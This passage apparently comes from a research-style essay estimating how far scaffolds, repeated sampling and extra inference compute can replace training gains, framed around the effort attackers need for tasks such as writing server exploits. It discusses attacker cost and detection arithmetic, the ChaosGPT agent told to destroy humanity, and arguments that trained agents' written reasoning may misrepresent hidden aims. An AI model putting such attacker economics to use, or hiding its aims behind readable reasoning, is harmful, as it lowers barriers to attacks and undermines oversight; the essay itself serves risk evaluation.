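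Another reader proposed asking what people would soon try anyway. ChaosGPT was an agent whose anonymous creator had told it to destroy humanity. Testing a copy of it in a controlled setting before releasing a model makes sense if users are about to build the same thing, since the test does little harm when the effort required is about to fall anyway. Building a better version that nobody would otherwise have attempted is much harder to justify, because it does real harm if it reduces the effort required when that would have stayed high for years. Evaluators have to judge which case they are in before they know what the scaffold can do.

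### Why some people think scaffolded agents are safer

A separate argument for preferring scaffolding to training concerns how an agent behaves. If an agent learns to pursue goals through training, that ability is stored in its weights and is hard to inspect. A scaffold can instead supply a written goal, prompt the model for a plan, and pass each step back to it as a new prompt, so people can read the goal and the steps.

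Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that agents of this second type significantly reduce the chance of a catastrophe in which humans lose control of AI. The argument rests on three problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend:

- Reward misspecification occurs when the reward used in training fails to capture what the developer wants. A scaffold can state the goal in ordinary language instead.
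- Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it astray in new situations. An agent that consults a written goal depends less on whatever goal training might have instilled.
- Uninterpretability means that people can't tell what a system is trying to do. A language agent stores its goals as text, and its behaviour is predictable in much the way a person's is, from what it appears to want and believe.

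They have suggested that the rise of such agents should cut risk estimates by roughly a factor of ten. That is a very large change to base on an agent design that developers may not keep.

Christiano held a similar view in 2023. He thought that, at a given level of capability, AI systems would be safer if they relied more on scaffolded agents and less on larger models. A language model that predicts what a person would do at each step would tend to avoid sub-plans that people would find unacceptable. And if the scaffold handles more of the task, the model inside it can be weaker.

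Habryka doubted that agents would stay this way. He expected developers to train them end to end, rewarding success on long, complicated tasks, because he thought this was the fastest route to capable agents. Such training needn't preserve steps that people can follow. He also expected models' written reasoning to become a less faithful record of how they reached their answers. Christiano agreed that this would happen for questions of a fixed difficulty, which models would learn to answer without writing anything out. But he predicted that overall performance would depend more and more on written reasoning and tools.

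Events since then partly support both predictions. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes some gains to post-training, which fits Habryka's prediction, and others to extra computing at the time of use, including longer chains of reasoning, which fits Christiano's. The result is less reassuring than the design Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, because a trained agent can also run inside a readable scaffold, and if training has given the model aims of its own, the text it writes may misrepresent them. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also asked whether language agents would be too slow to compete and whether their designers had considered attacks on the underlying model.

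Even if the argument is right, scaffolding is no safer in the hands of a criminal, who can read the scaffold's steps to see where an attack failed and fix it. An agent that faithfully follows a written goal will also follow a harmful one, unless something else makes it refuse. The philosopher Yum raised this objection to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in 2024, arguing that malicious people could exploit AI systems that do what their users want, and that aligning such systems would therefore probably make the world less safe. Kirk-Giannini replied that many of Yum's concerns were ones they shared, but that the original claim was about humans losing control.

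The better choice can therefore depend on which risk a developer wants to reduce. A developer worried mainly about its own agent's conduct has a reason to get more of the agent's ability from a readable scaffold and less from training. But if someone publishes or copies that scaffold, attackers can run it with any sufficiently capable open-weight model, and C₀ falls for every attacker.

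## How much of a training gain scaffolding can replace

A published scaffold lowers C₀ (the effort an attacker needs without the new training) only to the extent that it can replace training. Two early attempts to measure this, from 2023 and 2024, seem to have produced opposite results.

### Scaffolds priced in training compute

To estimate an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, Davidson and colleagues needed to know how much training compute an unenhanced model would take to reach the same score. Nobody trains a series of huge models to measure this, so they searched published results for a larger model that an enhanced smaller one had beaten. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's gave them a lower bound on the gain.

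One of their examples is LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), an agent scaffold in which the model proposes several next steps, tries or rates each one, reflects on what failed, and follows the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt containing a few worked examples. Common estimates put the training compute at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the gain was more than

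(2 × 10²⁵) / (2 × 10²⁴) = 10.

On that test, a scaffold replaced a tenfold increase in training compute, though each problem took about 80 times the usual inference compute.

Where no larger model supplied a match, Davidson and colleagues sometimes extrapolated. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that need facts from more than one source, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and LATS scored 39 points more than the simpler ReAct scaffold. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, then 39 points are worth a factor of

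10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

They call this figure very uncertain because it rests on two models. The estimated gain is enormous partly because extra training helped so little on HotpotQA. This is a weakness of the measure, since an enhancement can look powerful on any test where extra training helps little.

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. When an enhancement required fine-tuning, this typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The gains were often limited to certain kinds of tasks. Toolformer did better on other tests but not on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

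However, many of these enhancements are themselves training. The largest gain in the survey's summary, a factor of more than 3,900 measured by how often people preferred the answers, came from OpenAI's post-training of InstructGPT. A user who can't change the weights can use only the prompting and scaffolding methods, but their figures in the survey are still high: more than 26 for a few worked examples on one set of language tests, about 9 for step-by-step reasoning on some mathematics problems, and more than 10 for LATS. The figure for step-by-step reasoning shrank when Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from newer models.

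### METR's 195 tasks

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that varied the training and the scaffold separately. It used 195 moderately difficult tasks, such as repairing a broken server, copying a simple web game, answering hard science questions with a browser, and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its agents.

The simplest scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, which let the model run commands and Python code. GPT-4's base model completed 5% (±2 points) of the tasks with this scaffold after METR added an example of agent behaviour to the prompt. OpenAI's post-trained June 2023 release of GPT-4 completed 30% (±6 points). Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold gave about the same improvement.

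METR then kept the June release and changed the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, rewrote the prompts, and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one scored highest by a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, give or take 6, which was not a statistically significant difference. If the two margins of error were independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

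METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once a developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Two agents that METR adapted from open-source projects, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its simplest scaffold with the same model, so a user who downloads a scaffold may get less from the model than they would with a simple one.

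Some of METR's caveats suggest that the experiment exaggerated the effect of OpenAI's training. METR spent only a day or two trying to improve the base model's results. It also chose some groups of tasks partly because an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task in each, which may have inflated the differences between agents. Other caveats suggest that METR underestimated what outsiders could add. It could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's limited service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. OpenAI may also have optimised GPT-4 less for dangerous tasks than for tasks like those in the experiment, which would leave outsiders easier gains on the dangerous ones.

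The day or two is the most important caveat for the question of replacement, because the expert in the opening example spent two weeks. METR also never ran the base model in its better scaffolds:

| | Simplest scaffold | Most elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | 5% | not tested |
| GPT-4 after post-training | 30% | 38% |

METR measured how much scaffolding added on top of OpenAI's post-training. To work out how much of the 25-point gain from that training a user could have reproduced, we would need the model's score with scaffolding but without the training. A score of 10% would make scaffolding a poor substitute for post-training, and a score of 28% would make it a nearly complete one.

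### Why the two measurements seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement is only in the units. METR found that moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 was worth about 26 points, and the estimates that Davidson and colleagues used put the difference in training compute at about tenfold. On that scale, METR's 8-point scaffold gain corresponds to a factor of

10^(8/26) ≈ 2.

This estimate is very rough, because the two models differed in more than compute and METR had tuned its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4. But a factor of two is still well below the fivefold gain that most of the surveyed enhancements exceeded.

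The choice of tests probably explains some of the remaining difference. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that people who invent an enhancement tend to publish results on tasks that suit it, whereas METR used a mixture of tasks that nobody had designed the scaffold for. It is still difficult to carry gains from one set of tasks to another. According to *TransHarness* (2026), a correction to a coding agent's scaffold can be specific to the task that prompted it, even when the same underlying failure occurs in other tasks.

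Narrow gains may still be enough for an attacker. Someone who wants exploits for one kind of server doesn't need a scaffold that also helps with science questions. So although the survey's figures are a poor guide to general capability, they may fairly indicate what a specialist can achieve on a chosen task, provided the scaffold also works on flaws other than the one it was built around.

The models also differed in their earlier training. Much of the survey's evidence comes from models such as GPT-3, which nobody had trained to reason step by step or use tools, so a prompt or a scaffold could supply something they lacked. METR's scaffold work began after OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and call tools. That training had probably already fixed many of the failures a scaffold would otherwise have fixed.

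### Product scaffolds against plain ones

By 2026, developers were selling heavily engineered scaffolds, and people asked METR whether using plainer ones led it to underestimate the models. In February, METR compared the two kinds of scaffold by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. It ran GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. Triframe is METR's scaffold in which one copy of the model advises, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals before any action is taken.

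METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex was therefore probably worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison has limits. METR's wrappers around the two products were still rough, and it didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may suit Codex better, though METR doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon. METR also suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, but quadrupling the token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. More importantly, companies design these products for people who check on the work, and METR ran them unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help when no user was there to reply. A beginner who watches and answers questions might get more from the product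 than METR did.

METR compared competent scaffolds with each other. Its result suggests that an expert who already has a good scaffold for a recent model gains little by refining it, at least on long software tasks. The result doesn't show how much someone with a bad scaffold would gain by improving it.

### A weaker model in a better scaffold

Starace's experiment comes closer to the opening example, because it ran models of different strengths in the same three scaffolds. Starace published the hypotheses and the plan of analysis before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards. These are the success rates on the harder of the two sets of GAIA questions, leaving out attempts that a software fault affecting Anthropic's models had cut short:

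| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Although Opus is the stronger model, Sonnet with three roles beat Opus in ReAct by 18 points, and would still have won by 6 if every faulty attempt had counted as a failure. Haiku with three roles roughly matched Sonnet in ReAct. In these cases the scaffold more than made up, or nearly made up, for using a weaker model. But the better scaffold also widened the gap between Opus and Sonnet from 4 points in ReAct to 10 points when both had three roles, with Opus ahead, as expected from the argument about a better starting point.

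Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. This was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Opus apparently could benefit from a good scaffold on the harder questions even though it didn't need one on the easier ones.

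These figures probably overstate what a scaffold adds to a model as people normally use it. The ReAct runs had a different web tool and no text editor, so some of ReAct's deficit may come from its tools. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, so a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly restore something its developer had already trained it to do. The two scaffolds that shared the same tools give a cleaner comparison. Their scores differed by only 2 or 3 points for Opus and Sonnet, but by 26 for Haiku.

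Small tests of other tasks have also found large effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score on simulated customer-service work by 26.7 percentage points. Each condition had 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks.

### The same accuracy for a hundredth of the cost

A scaffold can also reduce effort without raising the best score anyone can reach. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied this in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of test results that records accuracy and cost. The data covered 18 models and eight benchmarks, typically with one general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark.

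In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching was worth roughly two years of progress. An attacker who pays for computing on every target would save money in the same way. On one scientific programming benchmark, the specialised scaffold made models both cheaper to run and more accurate, but on GAIA it helped some models and hurt others.

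In one analysis, a prediction based on cost and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

That result depends heavily on what Gundlach and colleagues compared. Nearly every contrast was with one general scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. If that scaffold is a poor baseline, all the alternatives will look good. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks, and most appeared on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. The researchers call the work a first pass and say they lack the data to tell whether scaffolds have improved over time.

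Some of the most striking figures in this debate come from the same leaderboard, so they are not independent support. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of programming tasks in a scaffold (or "harness") called SWE-agent and 34% in the general one. It also warns that different teams built these public scaffolds with different budgets, so the data can't show which features cause the gaps.

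The choice among scaffolds designed for programming had much less effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three such scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. One model did lose 5.8 to 7.5 points in one of the scaffolds. Otherwise the scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the most efficient scaffold and 2.6 million in a more basic one.

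The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. Gundlach and colleagues explained average scores after allowing for cost, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* explained success on individual tasks, using three models of fairly similar strength. Still, the contrast fits METR's February result. Replacing an unsuitable scaffold with a suitable one can make a very large difference, but switching between suitable scaffolds usually matters much less.

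### Where a scaffold can stand in for training

Scaffolding has the best chance of replacing training when a model can do the parts of a task but spoils the result with mistakes that can be caught. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace counted the runs in which a tool returned an error and the model still reached the right answer. The average was 38% in ReAct and 57% with three roles. Starace couldn't establish why, but an obvious possible reason is that a rater sends bad work back. Exploits can often be checked in a similar way, on a private copy of the software.

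The model also has to be capable enough to use the scaffolding. Haiku's success rate on the easier GAIA questions fell from 46% with ReAct to 23% when it had to plan first and execute afterwards. Davidson and colleagues noted that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and that step-by-step prompting helped larger models more. The case for replacing post-training with scaffolding is weakest for a base model that can barely act as an agent, though METR's short trial with GPT-4's base model doesn't show that two weeks of skilled work would fail.

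A scaffold can probably close the gap between neighbouring models more easily than the gap between distant ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. The later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Even with its best scaffold, the older model scored about 20 points below the newer models' lowest result. These results come from different teams, and someone may yet find a better scaffold for the older model, but none in this collection closed the gap, despite years of public effort on a popular test.

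The narrower spread for the newer models also suggests that developers have trained away many of the failures that programming scaffolds once fixed. A scaffold of about 100 lines of code brought Opus 4.5 to 76.8%, almost level with a far more elaborate one. Starace's results for Opus 4.7 show that this needn't hold for other kinds of work. Companies train models intensively for programming, and scaffolds may add more on tasks they have trained for less, including some dangerous ones. None of these experiments measured how well a scaffold replaces training for writing exploits, so applying their results to the opening example takes some guesswork.

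### Training a model inside its scaffold

So far the model and the scaffold have been separate parts that a user could combine freely. Developers increasingly train a model inside a particular scaffold and reward it for completing tasks there. The model then learns to use that scaffold's tools and follow its conventions, along with any more general skill.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) trained the same open-weight model separately in three coding scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software test, the best scores during training compare with the starting scores as follows:

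| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 points |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 points |

Someone using the untrained model in OpenCode could have gained 6.8 points by switching to OpenHands, about 70% of the gain from training in OpenCode. But training in OpenHands added another 6.4 points, which the user could not have gained by switching among these three scaffolds.

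A training gain can disappear when the model moves to another scaffold. *LEGO-RL* also tested KAT-Coder, a model trained for programming. In Claude Code, the scaffold its developers use when they report its results, KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher than the model it was built from. In OpenHands, it scored 0.4 points lower.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this dependence in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* by training one small model on work from four scaffolds at once. Reinforcement learning improved the model's average success rate across those four by less than one percentage point and produced no significant gain on a fifth scaffold that wasn't used in training. Success rates in the four scaffolds, averaged over six versions of the model, ranged from 2.1% to 9.3%. The choice of scaffold therefore mattered much more than the training, but the training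 was weak and the model small, so the comparison is little evidence about the most capable systems.

They also summarise experiments with larger effects. In Orchard, researchers trained separate models on examples from two scaffolds. The models solved 53.5–57.9% of tasks in the scaffold they had trained on and only 19.0–28.0% in the other. In OpenForge RL, a model trained in one scaffold improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two scaffolds it had never used. When the researchers included those two in the training, the gains rose to 9.5 and 20.3 points. So roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement carried over without training in the new scaffolds.

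Some of what a model learns in a scaffold seems to be general. *DCAS* (2026) found that training on examples of good planning from one scaffold also helped in scaffolds the model had never seen. It also found that base models varied less from scaffold to scaffold than fine-tuned ones, which suggests that training creates much of the dependence on a particular scaffold. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), researchers gave a model written guidance during training and then took it away, and the gains persisted. However, the model kept its full performance only if it also kept the tools that the researchers had developed alongside it. Training can thus replace a scaffold's written guidance more readily than its tools.

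The two routes are therefore hard to separate in such systems, but not impossible. Researchers can run the old and new models in several scaffolds and see how the difference changes. If P(m, s) is the success rate of model m in scaffold s, the gain from training is

P(new, s) − P(old, s),

and it can be large in one scaffold and zero in another. Nobody can then give a single figure for the training gain, or for the share of it that a user could have reproduced, without naming the scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained alongside its own scaffold. One version solved 24.7% of a set of software tasks in a scaffold from another team and 35.0% in its own, with the same weights.

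It is less clear how much the leading companies gain from improving a model and its scaffold together. Gundlach and colleagues observed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. They suggested that Anthropic might be improving the two together, but said their analysis couldn't show this. METR found no such advantage on its own tasks, even though Anthropic had optimised Claude Code for Claude models.

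If the dependence is strong, a thief with only the weights, or only the scaffold, would get less than the full performance. People who use the finished product get both. The scaffold is also hard to keep secret, since Anthropic accidentally leaked the one behind Claude Code in March 2026. If the model is open-weight, attackers can instead fine-tune it to suit whatever scaffold they already have.

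## How much of a training gain repeated attempts can replace

A user who can't build a scaffold can still run the same model repeatedly and keep the best result. This takes little skill, so wherever repetition can replace training, C₀ depends mostly on the price of computing.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

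pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a model that writes a working exploit 2% of the time, 100 attempts give

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

On a test that allows one attempt per task, this model would look almost harmless.

The 87% is far too optimistic if attempts on the same server tend to fail for the same reason. Here are four ways a model could average 2% across many servers:

| Success rate per attempt | One attempt | 100 attempts |
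|---|---|---|
| 2% on every server | 2% | 87% |
| 4% on half the servers, 0% on the rest | 2% | 49% |
| 20% on a tenth of the servers, 0% on the rest | 2% | 10% |
| 100% on one server in fifty, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that if success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for probabilities), the share of tasks still unsolved eventually falls only as a power of the number of attempts. In that case, a method with a lower success rate than another after one attempt can have a higher one after many.

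The user must also be able to recognise a success. Someone who picks one of the 100 outputs at random still has a 2% chance. Even a fairly good check may not be enough. Suppose a check passes every working exploit but also passes 5% of the broken ones. The share of passing outputs that work is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29,

so a user who relies on the first output to pass will succeed 29% of the time, however many attempts they can afford.

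### Cheap checks and costly ones

One success takes 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs a and checking it costs v, the expected cost of a success is

(a + v) / p.

A training gain is worth far more to an attacker when checking each attempt is expensive. If an attempt costs $2 and can be checked automatically on a private copy of the server for almost nothing, an exploit costs about $100 with a model that succeeds 2% of the time and $5 with a better-trained model that succeeds 40% of the time. The extra $95 would stop few serious attackers. But if an expert paid $100 an hour has to spend an hour on each check, the costs rise to $5,100 and $255, and the attacker also has to find the expert.

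Some attempts are slow. If each one takes a month in a laboratory, the 50 attempts that the weaker model needs on average would take more than four years if done one after another.

Others give the attacker away. Suppose each failed attempt on a live network carries a 10% chance of discovery, which ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + 0.10 × (1 − p)),

which is 17% for the 2% model and 87% for the 40% model. Unlimited computing can't close that gap.

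### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check rewards correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more often, and they have used pass@k to study the question.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. They tested mainly Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then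 overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model's score was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when each had 128 attempts per problem.

The pattern grew stronger as training went on. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
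|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is the better choice for a user who can make only one attempt, but the base model would be better for a user who can make 256 attempts and check the answers. The base model needs at least four attempts to match the trained model's success rate on one, since three would reach only 27.6% even if every problem were equally hard.

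A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

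The design of RLVR tends to keep a model close to what it can already do. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem provides no reward signal. In experiments by Cai, Fang and colleagues (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026), ordinary RLVR lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests.

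They then had a stronger model write solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what their own model could solve, trained their model on those solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the trained models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the base models did. Reinforcement learning alone can't be credited with the gain, because the stronger model's solutions added new information. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, or training on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised performance at every number of attempts they tested. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about RLVR, developers can extend what a model can solve with other kinds of training.

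Some researchers think RLVR can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did this, a possibility that Yue and colleagues had left open. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. On difficult tests, training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised the number of solvable problems above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. Longer training may therefore help or hurt depending on which problems the developer uses.

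According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR can remove a model's rare successes, which users could otherwise have found through repeated attempts. The evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics tests.

### Long tasks are different

Most of these experiments asked for a single answer. On long tasks errors compound, and restarting the whole run is an expensive remedy. If a model makes the right choice 80% of the time at each of 50 steps, the chance of a perfect run is

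0.80⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 70,000.

If a task has 50 steps and a model has an independent 80% chance of completing each one, the chance that a run succeeds is about 1 in 70,000. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes about 1 in 13. Few users would pay for 70,000 runs, so repetition is a poor substitute for training unless a scaffold can check and retry each step.

Two experiments from 2026 compare agents in this way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions needed two linked searches, for example to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching in each, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions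 that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved. With a single attempt, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%, which is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

Zhai and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that training expanded what the agent could do. If training were equally likely to add or remove the ability to answer a question, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that the agent couldn't answer it, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. The paper's own analysis suggests that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already used.

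*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent advantage from training. On four tests, covering programming, tool use, database queries and a grid game, trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. When the researchers allowed only a few turns per attempt, the trained agents' lead shrank, and they fell behind on some tasks.

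Training mainly taught the agents to recover from errors. When both models faced the same situation in the programming test, the trained one chose the better action only 46.8% of the time. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, that rose to 67.3%, and the trained model went on to finish the task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the other model. Beginners benefit most from this because they can't easily repair a failed run themselves. Starting again does not reproduce this gain, though a scaffold that notices mistakes might reproduce some of it.

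### Getting more from each attempt

Repeated attempts are a crude way to use inference compute. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get better single answers from base models without training the models or checking their answers.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Karan and Du's method raises each whole answer's probability to the fourth power, which favours the likelier answers. If one answer is twice as likely as another, it becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. Calculating this for every possible answer would be impossible, so the method writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. After several rounds, it extends the draft and repeats the process.

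These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on the short programming problems of HumanEval:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

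On mathematics, the method recovered 87% of the gain from training but used about nine times the usual number of tokens. A user who knew to lower the model's temperature setting, which makes it favour likelier words, could recover 67% of the gain with that change alone and almost no extra computing.

The comparison used small models and one reinforcement learning algorithm, and every task called for a single answer rather than a long series of actions. Reinforcement learning hardly improved Phi-3.5-mini's mathematics score (from 40.0% to 40.6%), so beating it there proves little. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which users of open-weight models have and users of a chatbot usually don't. Still, it doesn't require the user to recognise the right answer, as ordinary repeated attempts do.

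### The exchange rate between training and inference

A user can buy more inference compute, but not more pre-training for someone else's model. Knowing how much inference compute can replace a given amount of pre-training would let us estimate how much a user needs to make up for an older model.

Two older estimates, one by Jones in 2021 and one by the research institute Epoch AI, put a 100-fold increase in training compute on a par with a roughly 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If the same proportions hold at other scales, multiplying training compute by T is worth multiplying inference compute by

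T^1.5,

so a tenfold increase in training is worth about 32 times the inference. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues contains two cases to compare with this. The verifier that matched a more than 26-fold increase in training took some 200 times the inference compute, where the rule gives about 130. The LATS scaffold matched a more than tenfold increase with 80 times the inference, where the rule gives 32. Since both gains were lower bounds, the rule is at least in the right range.

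Reinforcement learning seems much easier to replace. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies the economics of AI progress, compared it with inference using OpenAI's published charts for o1, an early model trained to reason at length. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement, so multiplying it by R improves the score as much as multiplying inference by √R. Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore has the same effect as about three times as many tokens.

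Ord found a similar ratio between later models. OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on a software test and a science test. The rule predicts this ratio if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, but Ord inferred that amount, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. Whatever the cause, someone with the older model could match the newer one on those tests by paying for about three times as many tokens.

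Repeated attempts can't always replace a training gain. Ord notes that some combinations of model, method and test level off below 80% however much computing they get. Similarly, when METR quadrupled an agent's token budget, the agent's time horizon barely changed. Time can also be a limit, because a user can run 1,000 separate attempts at once but can't speed up a single chain of reasoning that way.

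In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord points out that gains from reinforcement learning are limited to tasks with checkable results that companies care enough about to train on. Repeated attempts also work best where results are easy to check, so the gains that RLVR produces most readily tend to be ones that users can partly reproduce by trying again. Writing exploits for software that an attacker can copy is a good candidate for both RLVR and repeated attempts.

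### Longer reasoning is a cost per use

Ord also argues that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from using more inference compute. When developers first turned base models into reasoning models, the training somewhat improved answers of a fixed length, but most of the improvement came from enabling the models to make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in Ord's example. The reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the cost of training, while the longer reasoning multiplied the cost of every use. Ord thinks this shift has large implications for governments that regulate computing.

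On this account, a developer can pay once to make longer reasoning useful, but someone must still pay for the reasoning each time. Comparing an old model and a new one at one attempt each then hides a difference in spending. If the new model uses 30 times as many tokens, the user could have bought 30 attempts with the old one at the same price per token. For a model with a 2% success rate and independent attempts, that gives

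1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

A new model that scores 40% would be no improvement for a user who can easily check the results, but a large improvement for one who can't.

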